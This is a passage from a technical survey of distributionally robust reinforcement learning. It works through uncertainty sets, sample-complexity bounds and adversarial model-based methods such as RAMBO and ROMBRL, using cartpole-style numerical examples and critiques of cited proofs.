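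A restricted class may not contain the best g. If the expectations are exact, the resulting error is conservative, because every choice of dual variable gives a lower bound on the worst-case mean. In the earlier example with next values of 10, 8 and 0, the best choice at ρ = 0.1 is 10, which gives 7.2. A function that returns 8 instead would give 6.4.

A class that is too flexible causes the opposite error. If no state-action pair occurs twice in the data, a large network can memorise the next value for each one by setting g(s,a) = V(s′). The average target then becomes 0.9 × 8.2 = 7.38 instead of 7.2, which is the same bias as from using a single sampled next state. With a KL set, memorising the data would remove all robustness. The fit must therefore share information between neighbouring states. A warning sign of memorisation is a much lower step 2 objective on held-out data than on training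 data.

The guarantees for this approach require data that cover the relevant states, completeness for Q, and a class of dual functions that is nearly rich enough. If completeness fails, the procedure can diverge, as it still would for the line with a fixed intercept. Ramesh and colleagues used the procedure to plan on their learned models without a guarantee that their networks were complete.

### Linear models with d-rectangular sets

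For one kind of model, completeness follows from the structure. In the factored sets described earlier, every transition is a mixture of d factors with known weights uᵢ(s,a), and the adversary alters each factor separately. Let wᵢ be the worst-case mean of V under factor i, and suppose the reward has the form Σ uᵢ(s,a)·θᵢ. The robust update is then

Q(s,a) = Σ uᵢ(s,a) · (θᵢ + γ·wᵢ).

This is linear in the weights for any V, so the linear functions of u are complete and the planner only has to find d numbers.

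With total variation, it can estimate them from ordinary transitions:

1. Pick a cap α and regress min(V(s′), α) on the weights u(s,a). The i-th coefficient estimates the average of min(V, α) under factor i.
2. For each factor, search for the α that maximises this coefficient minus ρ·(α − V_min).
3. Use the resulting wᵢ in the formula for Q, and repeat with the new values.

Suppose there are three factors, one each for the pole settling, tipping left and tipping right, with worst-case means of 90, 60 and 60. In a state that weights them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the worst-case mean is 84. Every transition in the dataset helps estimate the same three means.

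When Ghosh and colleagues apply their general bound to this case, the required number of samples grows with d², not with the number of states. This result assumes that the transitions are mixtures of d chosen factors. A precise cartpole simulator would need roughly 100 million factors, which makes d² about 10¹⁶. If the real transitions are not such mixtures, the method still converges to a linear function, but that function may be the robust value of a different system.

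### Robust natural actor-critic

Zhou and colleagues (2023) instead designed uncertainty sets whose worst case is easy to estimate. Their algorithm, robust natural actor-critic, alternates between a critic, which estimates the robust value of the current policy, and an actor, which improves the policy. According to Mandal and colleagues, the method can use either of two kinds of uncertainty set.

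The first uses double sampling. The simulator draws two or more next states from the same state and action, and the adversary may shift some weight from the better ones to the worse. Suppose it draws two and the adversary can change their weights from 50/50 to 40/60. In the example with values of 10, 8 and 0, the worst-case mean is then 7.96, compared with a nominal mean of 8.2. Each pair's reweighted mean is an unbiased estimate of the worst-case mean for this set.

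The second kind limits how far the adversary can move the average features of the next state. If the value is a linear function of the features, the worst case lowers its mean by the radius times the length of the weight vector, provided some valid distribution achieves the full shift. For example, if the value falls by 10 points per degree of lean and the adversary can add 0.1 degrees to the average lean, the worst-case mean is 1 point lower. This reduction doesn't depend on the kernel, so a single next state is enough for an unbiased estimate of the worst-case mean.

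These sets make the worst case easier to estimate but do not prevent divergence. According to Li and colleagues, convergence requires both kinds of set to have a size of order 1−γ. With two draws, shifting the weights to 40/60 can multiply the probability of a rare outcome by almost 1.2. Keeping this factor below 1/γ at γ = 0.99 limits the weights to about 49.5/50.5, which lowers the mean in the example by only 0.01. Mandal and colleagues add that the guarantee for the final policy also relies on a limit like that of Tamar and colleagues.

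Double sampling also needs a simulator that can return to the same state and draw again. Li, Leng and colleagues (2025) object in *ADARL* that this requires more samples and more computation. The uncertainty sets are also a compromise, because their shape depends on what is easy to estimate rather than on how the real system is likely to differ from the simulator.

### Chi-square Q-learning from one trajectory

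Mandal and colleagues keep the standard chi-square set and learn from a single continuing run, with no resets and no repeated draws. They start from another dual form:

worst-case mean = max over η of { η − √(1+ρ) · √( E₀[ max(η − V, 0)² ] ) }.

One next state gives an unbiased estimate of the expectation but not of its square root. They remove the root with the identity

√z = min over u > 0 of { z/(2u) + u/2 }.

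For z = 9, for instance, u = 3 gives exactly 3, and any other u gives more. Substituting this into the dual form produces

worst-case mean = max over η and u > 0 of { η − ½·√(1+ρ) · ( E₀[ max(η − V, 0)² ]/u + u ) }.

The expectation now enters linearly, so one next state is enough. In the running example, η ≈ 17.3 and u ≈ 9.6 give the correct chi-square value of 7.29.

The algorithm works in blocks:

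1. Freeze the current Q-function.
2. Use the next N transitions to learn η and u as functions of the state and action, by gradient steps.
3. Freeze these too, and use K further transitions to fit a linear Q-function to the robust targets.
4. Clip the result to the possible range of values and start the next block.

Very small values of u make the gradients unstable, so the algorithm keeps u above a floor ℓ. This lowers the worst-case mean by at most √(1+ρ)·ℓ/2.

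The error bound holds at every discount factor below 1, because the proof uses the contraction of the exact robust operator and counts the misfit as a separate error. Liang and colleagues had earlier proved convergence with the same kind of data, but only for values stored in tables and only in the limit of infinite data.

The number of transitions required is of order 1/ε⁶, so halving ε takes about 64 times as many, compared with 4 times at the usual rate of 1/ε². A smaller ε needs a lower floor, which makes the gradients larger and noisier.

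The result also requires the run to keep visiting every state-action pair and the three function classes to fit well enough. The bound divides errors in η and u by a number that measures how distinct the features are. With features of length at most 1, this number is at most one over the number of features, so 100 features multiply those errors by at least 100. Poor function classes still cause large errors. In the example with two leans, clipping would stop the updates from growing without limit, but the misfit would make the bound useless.

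### Mixture sets: fixing the adversary before each fit

Li and colleagues use mixture sets, in which the adversary chooses weights over K simulators in each state. For these sets, they avoid both the limit on the adversary and the completeness assumption. They treat the adversary as a second player whose policy ω sets the weights in each state. When ω is fixed, the system is an ordinary one.

To evaluate a policy π, the algorithm does the following:

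1. Start with any ω, such as equal weights everywhere.
2. Simulate a long run in which π picks the action, ω picks the simulator, and that simulator produces the next state. From this run, fit a linear function Q(s,a,k), the expected return if the controller takes action a and simulator k produces the next state.
3. Average over the controller's actions to get H(s,k), the value to the controller of each simulator in each state.
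4. Update ω so that it favours simulators with low values. If all weights are allowed, the new weight of simulator k is proportional to e^(−(weighted sum of all H(s,k) so far)/λ), where λ controls how quickly the weights change.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and return a weighted average of the value estimates.

Step 2 converges because the run and the update now use the same dynamics. In the example with two leans, suppose ω always sends the pole to two degrees. All later data then come from that lean, and the planner fits the line only there. Each pass multiplies u by 0.99 instead of 1.188, so the errors shrink. The algorithm computes ω only at the states it visits, so its memory use does not grow with the number of states.

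To improve the policy, the planner solves a small game in each state it visits, with the controller's actions as rows, the simulators as columns and Q(s,a,k) as the payoffs. The solution may randomise over actions, as is usual for s-rectangular sets. The method needs a finite number of actions because it solves these games.

Li and colleagues prove a 1/ε² rate, which no method can improve by more than logarithmic factors, because ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which all K simulators are identical. Their guarantee does not restrict the discount factor or how much the simulators differ.

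The constants are much less favourable. They depend on a number D, which is at least 1 and measures how much more often some policy and adversary visit a region than a chosen reference distribution does. The theorem covers only accuracies of

ε ≥ 128·D²·(largest approximation error)/(1−γ)³.

At γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the linear function must fit the values of every policy and every adversary to within 8 × 10⁻⁹, even with D = 1. D can also be very large for a nearly deterministic simulator, because a good controller keeps the system close to a single state. The guarantee therefore shows that the approach is sound in principle, but not that a practical set of features will give an accurate policy.

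### Few samples or little computation

An algorithm can need few samples and still take too much computation to run. The algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues, which learns from live interaction, is an example. Its sample bound grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate functions. A class with 100 parameters and ten possible values for each has 10¹⁰⁰ members, but the logarithm is only about 230. However, the algorithm keeps every function that fits the data well enough and selects the one with the highest predicted return. Done literally, this requires searching through 10¹⁰⁰ functions.

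Evaluating a policy over a general non-rectangular uncertainty set is NP-hard even when the planner knows every parameter of the problem and so needs no data.

Robust fitted Q-iteration needs little computation per pass if the functions are linear. With neural networks, each fit is a non-convex optimisation problem that gradient descent may not solve, but the theory assumes that each fit finds the best function in the class. The mixture-set method has guarantees on both the number of samples and the amount of computation it needs, but only with linear functions and simulators that mix quickly, meaning that the influence of the starting state fades fast.

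### What each method assumes

| Method | Uncertainty set | Main assumptions | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected value iteration | Any (s,a)-rectangular set that meets the 1/γ condition | Linear values; a model that gives the worst case at visited states | At γ = 0.99, the adversary can raise a probability by only about 1%, except for transitions that end the run |
| Averagers | Any (s,a)-rectangular set | Values are weighted averages of stored values; a model that gives the worst case | The number of stored points grows quickly with dimension |
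| Robust fitted Q-iteration | Total variation, with extensions to other φ-divergences | Completeness; a rich enough class of dual functions; good coverage | Completeness is hard to check, and overfitting the dual function weakens the robustness |
| Linear model | d-rectangular | Transitions are mixtures of d factors with known weights; rewards are linear in the weights | Precise systems need an enormous number of factors |
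| Robust natural actor-critic | Double-sampling or feature-based | Set size of order 1−γ; for double sampling, a simulator that can repeat a draw | Little protection at long horizons |
| Chi-square Q-learning | Chi-square | Near-completeness; distinct features; a run that keeps visiting every state-action pair | About 1/ε⁶ transitions |
| Mixture-set policy iteration | Weighted mixtures of K simulators | Access to all K simulators; finitely many actions; fast mixing; linear functions that fit the values of all policies | Very small approximation errors required at long horizons |

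## Learning from fixed data or live interaction

The sample counts for tabular problems assume access to a generative model, which lets the learner sample the nominal dynamics at any state and action. Offline and online learners don't have this access, but the robust value still depends on states that the policy might reach only under other dynamics in the uncertainty set.

Most of the theory for these settings uses undiscounted episodes of H steps. Values then range from 0 to H, and H replaces the effective horizon.

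### What a fixed dataset must cover

Suppose the data come from a good controller that keeps the pole within two degrees of upright. If the cart behaves as before, these data are enough for a similar policy. But a gust could tip the pole to eight degrees, and the policy's robust value depends on whether it recovers from there, which the data don't show.

In *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023) distinguish two causes of this problem. The new policy takes different actions from the old controller, and the deployed system responds differently from the one that produced the data. Ordinary offline learning only has to deal with the change of policy.

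Their coverage condition accounts for both. Let d_b(s,a) be the share of the data at a given state and action, and d_P(s,a) the share of time that the best robust policy spends there under kernel P. At every step of the episode, the coefficient

C = max over P in 𝒰 of Σ d_P(s,a)² / d_b(s,a)

must be finite. It equals 1 if the data match the policy's behaviour under every kernel in the set.

For example, suppose the pole leans steeply in 1 per cent of the data, and the best robust policy also spends 1 per cent of its time in steep leans under the nominal kernel. If only the nominal kernel mattered, C would be 1. If the worst kernel raises the policy's share to 20 per cent, C is 0.8²/0.99 + 0.2²/0.01, or 4.6. If steep leans made up only 0.01 per cent of the data, C would be about 400, and if the data contained none, C would be infinite. The number of trajectories needed grows in proportion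 to C.

The shape of the uncertainty set also affects C. KL and chi-square adversaries cannot add new outcomes, so if the state space is finite and the old controller sometimes took the right actions in all the relevant states, C is finite, though it can be very large. A total variation adversary can send the pole to an angle that never occurs in the data, which makes C infinite.

Blanchet and colleagues call the condition "robust partial coverage" because it concerns only the best robust policy. Earlier methods, including robust fitted Q-iteration, needed data that covered every policy, or a minimum share of data at every state and action. With partial coverage, the data need not include cases where a controller pushes the wrong way. The weakness is that nobody can compute C in advance, because it depends on the unknown kernel and best policy.

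### Being cautious twice

The method of Blanchet and colleagues applies one layer of caution for scarce data and another for shifted dynamics:

1. Fit a nominal kernel to the data by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the candidate model that gives the observed next states the highest probability.
2. Keep every candidate whose predictions are close to those of the fitted model on the data. With high probability, this confidence region contains the true nominal kernel.
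3. Draw an uncertainty set around each kernel in the region. Score each policy by its lowest value over all of these sets.
4. Output the policy with the highest score.

The table compares two controllers with γ = 0.99. The total variation radius is 0.01, which adds one percentage point to the probability of a fall at each step.

| | Rarely tried controller | Well-tested controller |
|---|---|---|
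| Estimated chance of a fall per step | 1% | 1.5% |
| Highest chance consistent with the data | 2% | 1.6% |
| Value at the estimate | 50.3 | 40.2 |
| Value with caution about dynamics only | 33.6 | 28.8 |
| Value with caution about data only | 33.6 | 38.7 |
| Value with both | 25.2 | 28.0 |

Robust training on the estimated model would select the rarely tried controller, even though its low fall rate may be due to chance. A method that is cautious only about the data would select the well-tested controller and predict a value of 38.7, but shifted dynamics could reduce that to 28.0.

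For total variation sets, the loss is at most of order

H² · √( C · log M / n ),

where n is the number of trajectories and M is a count of the candidate models. In a finite state space, log M is about S²A, apart from a logarithm, so the method needs about C·H⁴·S²·A/ε² trajectories. For large state spaces, Blanchet and colleagues use smooth kernel models or wide neural networks. With the kernel models, log M grows only as a power of log n and does not depend on the number of states.

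KL sets multiply the loss by e^(H/λ)/ρ, where λ is a lower limit on the dual variable. At H = 100 and λ = 20, the exponential is 148, which multiplies the number of trajectories by about 22,000.

The guarantee also assumes that the learner can solve steps 3 and 4 exactly, which requires searching over policies, candidate kernels and shifted kernels together. Neural methods for fixed data replace this search with gradient steps, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

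### Finite tables and linear models

A simpler form of caution works in a finite state space. Shi and Chi (2022) run robust value iteration on the estimated kernel and subtract a penalty from each value, with larger penalties for state-action pairs that are rarer in the data. Their sample bound for KL sets needs only partial coverage and matches a lower bound up to powers of the horizon.

Blanchet and colleagues point out that this bound avoids the exponential factor but grows as two other quantities shrink: the smallest non-zero share of the data at any state-action pair, and the smallest non-zero transition probability under the best policy. On the cartpole grid with 200 million pairs, the smallest share is at most 5 × 10⁻⁹. It is an open question whether a method for large state spaces can avoid both the exponential factor and dependence on these two quantities.

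In linear models with d-rectangular sets, all states share the same d factors, so the data need not cover every kind of state. In the earlier example with three factors, a dataset with no steep leans can still identify all three if the weights vary enough between the states it contains. If every state weights them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, no amount of data will separate them.

Ghosh and colleagues report error rates of √(d/N) or √(d³/N) for such models, depending on the coverage assumption, where d is the number of factors and N is the number of trajectories. With 100 factors, the second rate requires 10,000 times as many trajectories as the first for the same accuracy.

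### A disaster the learner never sees

Live interaction lets the learner collect data it lacks, but it may not fully solve the coverage problem. The learner interacts only with the nominal system, which may never enter the states that matter.

Suppose an upright pole never falls during training. If it were on the floor, the controller could try to right it by swinging left or right. On cart A, swinging left succeeds with probability 0.9 and swinging right with probability 0.3. On cart B, these probabilities are reversed. Each episode starts with the pole upright and lasts three steps, and the controller earns a reward of 1 for each step the pole is upright.

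With a total variation radius of 0.1, the adversary can knock the pole over with probability 0.1 per step and lower the chance of recovery by 0.1. The robust value then works out as follows:

- At the second step, an upright pole is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9.
- At the second step, a fallen pole is worth 0.8 with the better swing and 0.2 with the worse one.
- At the start, the value is 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 2.79 with the better swing and 2.73 with the worse one.

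The learner sees only upright poles, so its data are identical on both carts. Whatever rule it uses, on at least one cart it will choose the worse swing at least half the time, losing at least 0.03 per episode on average. More training does not reduce this loss, so it adds up to at least 30,000 over a million episodes.

This example is adapted from *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). They measure performance by robust regret, the sum over K episodes of the gap between the best robust value and the robust value of the policy used. If a learner improves, its regret grows more slowly than K, for instance as √K. Lu and colleagues prove that with total variation sets, every learner has regret of at least order ρ·H·K on one of two such systems.

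The same problem is easy with generative model access, because the learner can place the pole on the floor and try each swing a few dozen times. A fixed dataset with enough recoveries would also make it easy. A KL or chi-square uncertainty set would remove the difficulty too, but only by excluding the possibility that the pole falls.

Lu and colleagues note that the problem remains if the fall is possible in training but very rare, with a probability of 2^(−H), which at H = 100 is about once in 10³⁰ steps. An earlier paper by Dong and colleagues (2022) assumed that every state could follow every other and claimed regret of order √K. Lu and colleagues found an error in its proof that invalidates the result.

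### Assuming that the worst state is worth nothing

Lu and colleagues make learning possible again by assuming that the lowest robust value of any state is zero. The simplest case is a fail state, where the system earns no reward and stays forever. Cartpole has one if the run ends when the pole falls.

This works because a total variation adversary makes only the worst state more likely. If that state is worth zero whatever the controller does, the learner has nothing to find out there. Ordinary exploration reaches the other states often enough.

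Formally, when the lowest value is zero,

worst-case mean = (1−ρ) · min over p of Σ p(s′)·V(s′),

where p may give each next state at most 1/(1−ρ) times its nominal probability. In the earlier example with values of 10, 8 and 0 and a radius of 0.1, the adversary can raise the probability of a fall only from 0.1 to 0.111. The mean is then 8.0, and multiplying by 0.9 gives 7.2, the same as the total variation result.

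The assumption fails for a cart that can swing its pole back up, as in the example with two carts. A designer could impose it by adding an imaginary dead state to which the adversary may send the system. The robust value in that example would then be 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71, whichever swing the controller prefers. The learner's ignorance would no longer do any harm, but only because the objective would treat every deviation as fatal, even one the cart could recover from. With no adversary (ρ = 0), the extra state changes nothing, so ordinary reinforcement learning satisfies the assumption without any change to its objective.

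Under this assumption, Lu and colleagues give an algorithm for finite state spaces. Before each episode, it estimates the transition probabilities from observed frequencies and runs robust value iteration backwards from the last step. To encourage the learner to explore unfamiliar actions, it adds a bonus to each action's value that shrinks as the learner tries that action more often. The learner then follows the policy with the highest estimated values.

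The algorithm needs about

min{H, 1/ρ} · H²·S·A/ε²

episodes. At H = 100 and ρ = 0.1, this is a tenth of the number for ordinary learning, the same reduction that Shi and colleagues found with a generative model.

Their application is a warehouse whose customer demand may differ from the demand in training. If the backlog of unfilled orders passes a threshold, the warehouse enters an emergency state for the rest of the episode and earns nothing more. This satisfies the assumption, and S·A becomes the sum of the storage capacity and the backlog threshold, multiplied by the largest possible order.

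### Optimistic learning with function approximation

The bonus depends on counting visits, which is useless when the learner hardly ever sees the same state twice. Ghosh and colleagues replace the counts with a set of plausible value functions. They start with a class of candidate Q-functions, one for each step of the episode, and a class of dual functions. Each episode then proceeds as follows:

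1. **Optimistic choice.** Among the Q-functions that are still plausible, pick the one that predicts the highest robust return from the starting state. Run its greedy policy for one episode on the nominal system.
2. **New data.** Add the observed transitions to a separate dataset for each step h.
3. **Learned dual variable.** For each candidate Q-function at step h+1, fit a dual function g(s,a) to the data, as in robust fitted Q-iteration.
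4. **Plausibility test.** Use g to compute robust targets for step h. Keep a candidate at step h if its total squared error on these targets is within a tolerance β of the smallest error that any function in the class achieves.

After K episodes, the method outputs one of the K policies at random.

If the optimistic choice's high prediction is correct, the policy is good. If it is wrong, and the error lies in states that the policy visits, the new transitions should help to rule out the function. The test is whether the function agrees with the robust targets. The reward earned in the episode is not enough to judge this, because a policy can do well in the nominal system and still have a poor worst case.

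The theorem does not limit the amount of computation, and nobody knows how to search the set of plausible functions efficiently in general.

### The robust Bellman–Eluder dimension

The number of episodes the method needs depends on how often a new policy can reveal an error that earlier policies did not. Ghosh and colleagues measure this with the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension.

For a candidate f, the robust Bellman residual at step h is

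ξ(s,a) = f_h(s,a) − (T_h f_{h+1})(s,a),

where T_h is the robust Bellman operator. The residual is zero everywhere if f solves the robust Bellman equation. Running policy i on the nominal system produces a distribution μᵢ over the states and actions at step h, and E_μᵢ[ξ] is the average residual along the way. A new distribution μ is ε-dependent on μ₁, …, μₙ if every candidate's residual satisfies

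|E_μ[ξ]| ≤ ε + √( E_μ₁[ξ]² + … + E_μₙ[ξ]² ).

This means that any function that looks accurate on average under all the earlier policies must also look accurate under the new one. If some function violates the inequality, μ is independent of the earlier distributions, and data from the new policy can provide new information. For each step h, there is a longest possible sequence in which every distribution is independent of those before it at some common level above ε. The dimension d is the largest of these lengths over all steps.

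In a linear model with three factors, each residual is a weighted sum of three features. Once three policies have linearly independent average features, the average residual of any fourth policy is a linear combination of theirs, so the dimension is about three, up to a logarithmic factor. In a finite table it can be as large as S·A, because an error at one state-action pair may not show up at any other.

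### The bounds for three distances

Let L be the logarithm of the number of pairs of candidate Q-functions and dual functions, with some smaller terms. The table gives the number of steps that Ghosh and colleagues say is sufficient, multiplied by ε² and with constants omitted. The example uses H = 100, d = 100, L = 500, ρ = 0.1 and ε = 1.

For comparison, the last column gives earlier bounds for finite state spaces by He and colleagues (2025), as Ghosh and colleagues report them. These bounds contain a visitation ratio R, which limits how many times more often the system can visit a state under shifted dynamics than in training. As before, p∧ is the smallest non-zero transition probability.

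| Uncertainty set | Ghosh and colleagues | In the example | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | H⁵·min{H, 1/ρ}²·d·L | 5 × 10¹⁶ | R·H⁵·S³·A |
| Chi-square | H⁵·(1+√ρ)²·d·L | 9 × 10¹⁴ | R·H⁵·(1+√ρ)²·S³·A |
| KL | H⁵·ρ²·d·L | 5 × 10¹² | R·H³·(1 + H·√S/(ρ·p∧))²·S·A |

The total variation bound needs a fail state, for the reason Lu and colleagues gave. All three bounds also need completeness and a rich enough dual class.

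None of the new bounds depends directly on the number of states, but this generality makes them looser when the states fit in a table. In that case, d·L becomes S²A², and the total variation bound exceeds that of Lu and colleagues by a factor of H²·min{H, 1/ρ}·S·A. For linear models with total variation sets, Ghosh and colleagues cite a specialised method by Liu and colleagues (2024) that needs fewer steps by a factor of H² and comes within a factor of H of the lower bound.

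#### Why the KL bound is doubtful

The KL bound cannot be right at small radii. It goes to zero as ρ does, but at ρ = 0 the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning, which needs data. The factor ρ² comes from bounding the dual loss by a multiple of H·ρ, which leaves out a term that can be as large as H at any radius.

The proof has a more serious gap. It writes a policy's loss as a sum of residuals along trajectories of the worst-case kernel, but then evaluates those residuals along nominal trajectories without limiting how much the two kinds of trajectory can differ. This does little harm with total variation and a fail state, because the worst-case kernel never makes any state other than the fail state more likely. With KL divergence, however, the worst-case kernel can make rare states far more likely.

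In the example with two carts, suppose the upright pole falls with probability 10⁻³⁰ per step in training. A KL adversary with a radius of 0.1 can raise this to 0.0016, and choosing the worse swing then loses about 0.001 per episode. Under the stated bound, the loss should be below 0.0004 after about 2 × 10⁸ steps, multiplied by constants and a logarithm. But a learner would need about 10³⁰ steps to see one fall, and until then it can only guess which swing is worse.

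The bound of He and colleagues avoids this contradiction because R would be about 10²⁷. Ghosh and colleagues present it as an advantage that their theory has no such ratio, but some quantity of this kind seems unavoidable, at least for KL sets.

### The method on Cartpole

Ghosh and colleagues' experiments used two small neural networks for the Q-function and one for the dual function. The learner explored by taking random actions, always at first and 5 per cent of the time after 200 episodes, rather than by searching a set of plausible functions. So the experiments test the learned dual variable but not the optimistic exploration behind the theorem.

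"Distributionally robust model-based reinforcement learning in large state spaces" trains for 500 episodes on the standard cartpole simulator with a total variation uncertainty set, then tests the policies with random actions, a weaker push or a different pole length. With poles from 25 to 200 per cent of normal length, the robust policy stayed near the maximum score of 500, while the best non-robust method scored between about 330 and 480. When the push was 40 to 80 per cent weaker, the robust policy scored between 150 and 400, while DQN, a standard neural version of Q-learning, stayed below about 260.

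There are reasons to be careful with these results. The radius was 0.6 for the random-action test and 0.5 for the other two. Ghosh and colleagues write that they chose the radius by performance on the nominal cart, but that performance is the same in all three tests, so it cannot by itself explain the different radii. Each score also comes from only three training runs.

The standard simulator is also deterministic, which simplifies the robust objective. When only one next state is possible and a fall has value zero, the total variation update is r + γ·(1−ρ)·V(s′). This is ordinary Q-learning with a smaller discount factor, γ·(1−ρ), which is 0.396 at γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.6. A comparison with a non-robust learner using that discount factor would have been informative, but all the methods used 0.99.

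The neural method also scored up to five times as high as the finite-state algorithm of Lu and colleagues at the same radius. Both methods have the same robust objective, so the difference probably comes from dividing the states into cells and from the training procedure, not from greater robustness.

### Several learners, and machines that run indefinitely

With several learners, one agent's reaction to a disturbance can disturb the others. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2026) extends the approach to agents that each have their own rewards and uncertainty set. The aim is an equilibrium in which no agent can improve its robust value by changing only its own strategy.

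Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, so methods that list them all soon become impractical. The new regret bound grows as √K and does not depend directly on the number of joint actions. It depends instead on a coefficient that measures how well small errors on past data guarantee accurate predictions for new joint policies. The theory again requires that the shifted dynamics produce only outcomes that are possible in training, and total variation sets need a further assumption to ensure this.

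Yang and colleagues proved the minimax rate for average reward in machines that run indefinitely, assuming access to a generative model. They call learning from live interaction a natural next step.

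## Training neural policies against an adversarial learned model

Neural networks can model robots with dozens of state variables, but a planner that uses them cannot find the worst-case dynamics exactly. The methods in this section train an adversary or run a gradient search to find dynamics that lower the policy's return. If the search misses the worst dynamics in the uncertainty set, the computed robust value is too high. The policy's return can then fall below that value even when the true dynamics lie inside the set.

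Adversarial training of policies predates its use with learned models. In 2017, Pinto and colleagues introduced robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), in which one policy controls a simulated robot, an adversarial policy pushes on it, and the two take turns training. RARL needs many simulator steps because neither policy explores deliberately.

### RH-UCRL: exploring with both players

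*Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curi, Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) introduced RH-UCRL, an algorithm that learns a model and uses the model's uncertainty to guide both players. RH-UCRL separates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise that more data can't remove.

Suppose the model predicts a lean of 3 degrees after some push, and the lack of data leaves a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. With a confidence multiplier of 2, the true prediction could be anywhere from 2 to 4 degrees. Each episode then has three steps:

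1. Choose the controller with the best return against its worst adversary, assuming the most favourable prediction in the range at every step.
2. Choose the adversary that does the most damage to this controller, assuming the least favourable prediction.
3. Run both on the real system and add the transitions to the data.

The controller therefore tries unfamiliar actions that might work well, and the adversary tries unfamiliar disturbances that might do harm. At the end, the method outputs the controller with the highest pessimistic value. Because the adversary can knock the pole over during training, the learner can also learn to recover, which was impossible in the example with two carts. However, someone must be able to apply the disturbances to the training system. For a car's braking system, this means changing the road surface.

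Curi and colleagues prove that the average robust regret per episode tends to zero for suitable Gaussian-process models. Their bound contains a factor C^H, where H is the episode length and C measures how strongly the dynamics and policies amplify small differences. If the dynamics neither shrink nor amplify differences, C is at least 2, so this factor is at least about 10³⁰ at H = 100.

The theorem also assumes that the confidence ranges hold at every state and that the planner solves both optimisation problems exactly. The practical version replaces the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks and the exact solutions with gradient steps, so neither assumption is certain to hold.

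In tests on simulated robots, Curi and colleagues froze each trained policy and then trained a new adversary against it for 200 episodes. On Inverted Pendulum, a task much like cartpole, only RH-UCRL kept the pendulum up. Two other methods had learned to balance it with an adversary present during training but failed against the new one: RAP, which trains against several adversaries, and a version of RH-UCRL whose adversary did not explore.

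### RAMBO: making the learned model the adversary

A method that learns from a fixed dataset cannot apply disturbances to the real system. *RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) removes the separate adversary and trains the model itself to lower the policy's return.

The theory behind RAMBO considers all models whose squared total variation distance from the fitted model, averaged over the dataset, is below a limit. This set contains the real kernel with high probability, so a policy's lowest value over the set is a lower bound on its real value. To search for that lowest value, RAMBO compares the value of each simulated outcome with the average. In the earlier example, the next values are 10, 8 and 0, and their probability-weighted mean is 8.2. The update makes the outcome worth 10 less likely, the one worth 8 slightly more likely, and the one worth 0 much more likely.

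After fitting the model to the data, the algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Simulate short runs of two or five steps from states in the dataset, and improve the policy on a mixture of simulated and real transitions.
2. Update the model to reduce λ·(value of the policy) − (average log-likelihood of the data), with λ = 0.0003.

The likelihood term keeps the model accurate where there is data. Elsewhere, only the network's generalisation constrains the adversary, so the policy learns to avoid unfamiliar states.

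The guarantee no longer holds, for two reasons. First, a fixed weight λ replaces the limit on distance, so the radius is unknown and the model may fall outside the uncertainty set. Second, a few gradient steps replace the exact minimum, so the resulting value may not be a lower bound.

The adversary still helped in practice. Across twelve datasets from simulated robots, removing it lowered the average score from 69 to 58, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert. But Rigter and colleagues chose the best of three settings for each dataset, and on some datasets the best setting had no adversary. They also tested the policies on the same dynamics that produced the data, so the gain shows protection against estimation error but not against a changed system.

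### ROMBRL: a policy that anticipates the model's response

Chen and colleagues' ROMBRL accounts for how the worst model depends on the policy, which RAMBO's alternating updates leave out. It treats training as a leader–follower (Stackelberg) game in which the policy leads and the model is trained to respond in the most harmful way.

#### Why taking turns can be unstable

Suppose the controller has a single parameter x, its bias to the left or right, and the model has a single parameter y, the strength and direction of the wind. The return is x·y, so the controller raises it by matching its bias to the wind, and the adversary lowers it by setting the wind against the bias. The fitted model has no wind, and the adversary incurs a penalty of 0.05·y² for departing from it. The robust choice is x = 0.

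If each player follows its own gradient with a step size of 0.2 and treats the other as fixed, the updates are

x ← x + 0.2·y and y ← y − 0.2·(x + 0.1·y).

The controller chases the wind, the wind turns against it, and the pair spirals away from zero by about 1 per cent per step.

The leader's update takes the response into account. For a given x, the worst wind is y = −10x, so raising x by 1 eventually lowers y by 10. The controller's gradient becomes y − 10x instead of y. In general, with policy parameters θ, model parameters φ, return J and the model's penalised loss L, the corrected gradient is

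∂J/∂θ − (∂²L/∂φ∂θ)ᵀ · (∂²L/∂φ²)⁻¹ · ∂J/∂φ.

With a policy step of 0.02 and a model step of 0.2, the corrected updates converge to zero at about 5 per cent per step, and the uncorrected updates at only 0.8 per cent. Slowing the policy down is therefore enough to stabilise this example, even without the correction.

The full version of ROMBRL also adjusts the penalty weight, raising it when the model has moved too far from the data and lowering it otherwise. The policy's gradient accounts for this adjustment as well. For convergence, the model must update much faster than the penalty weight, and the penalty weight much faster than the policy.

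The full correction vanishes once the model has reached the worst point of the set, because a small change in the policy then moves the worst model along the boundary, with no first-order effect on the return. The correction can only help while the model lags behind the worst point, as it usually does with neural networks.

#### What the second-order step costs

The matrix of second derivatives for a network with a million weights has a trillion entries. Chen and colleagues approximate this matrix with products of first derivatives and invert the result using the Woodbury identity, an algebraic shortcut, so computation grows in proportion to the number of weights. Their method took 32 milliseconds per training epoch, compared with 28 for RAMBO and 18 for MOBILE, a non-robust model-based method.

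The cited theorem guarantees convergence only to a local equilibrium, and only if training starts close to that equilibrium, the functions are smooth, the gradient estimates are unbiased and the step sizes shrink. Approximating the second derivatives generally introduces bias, so even this local guarantee no longer strictly applies.

In an ablation on one Walker2d dataset, alternating updates gave the lowest return. The correction with a fixed penalty weight helped only slightly, and the full version helped much more.

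#### An average limit is not rectangular

ROMBRL's uncertainty set limits the KL divergence averaged over the dataset. The set is not rectangular, because all state-action pairs share this limit and a large change at one leaves less room for change at the others.

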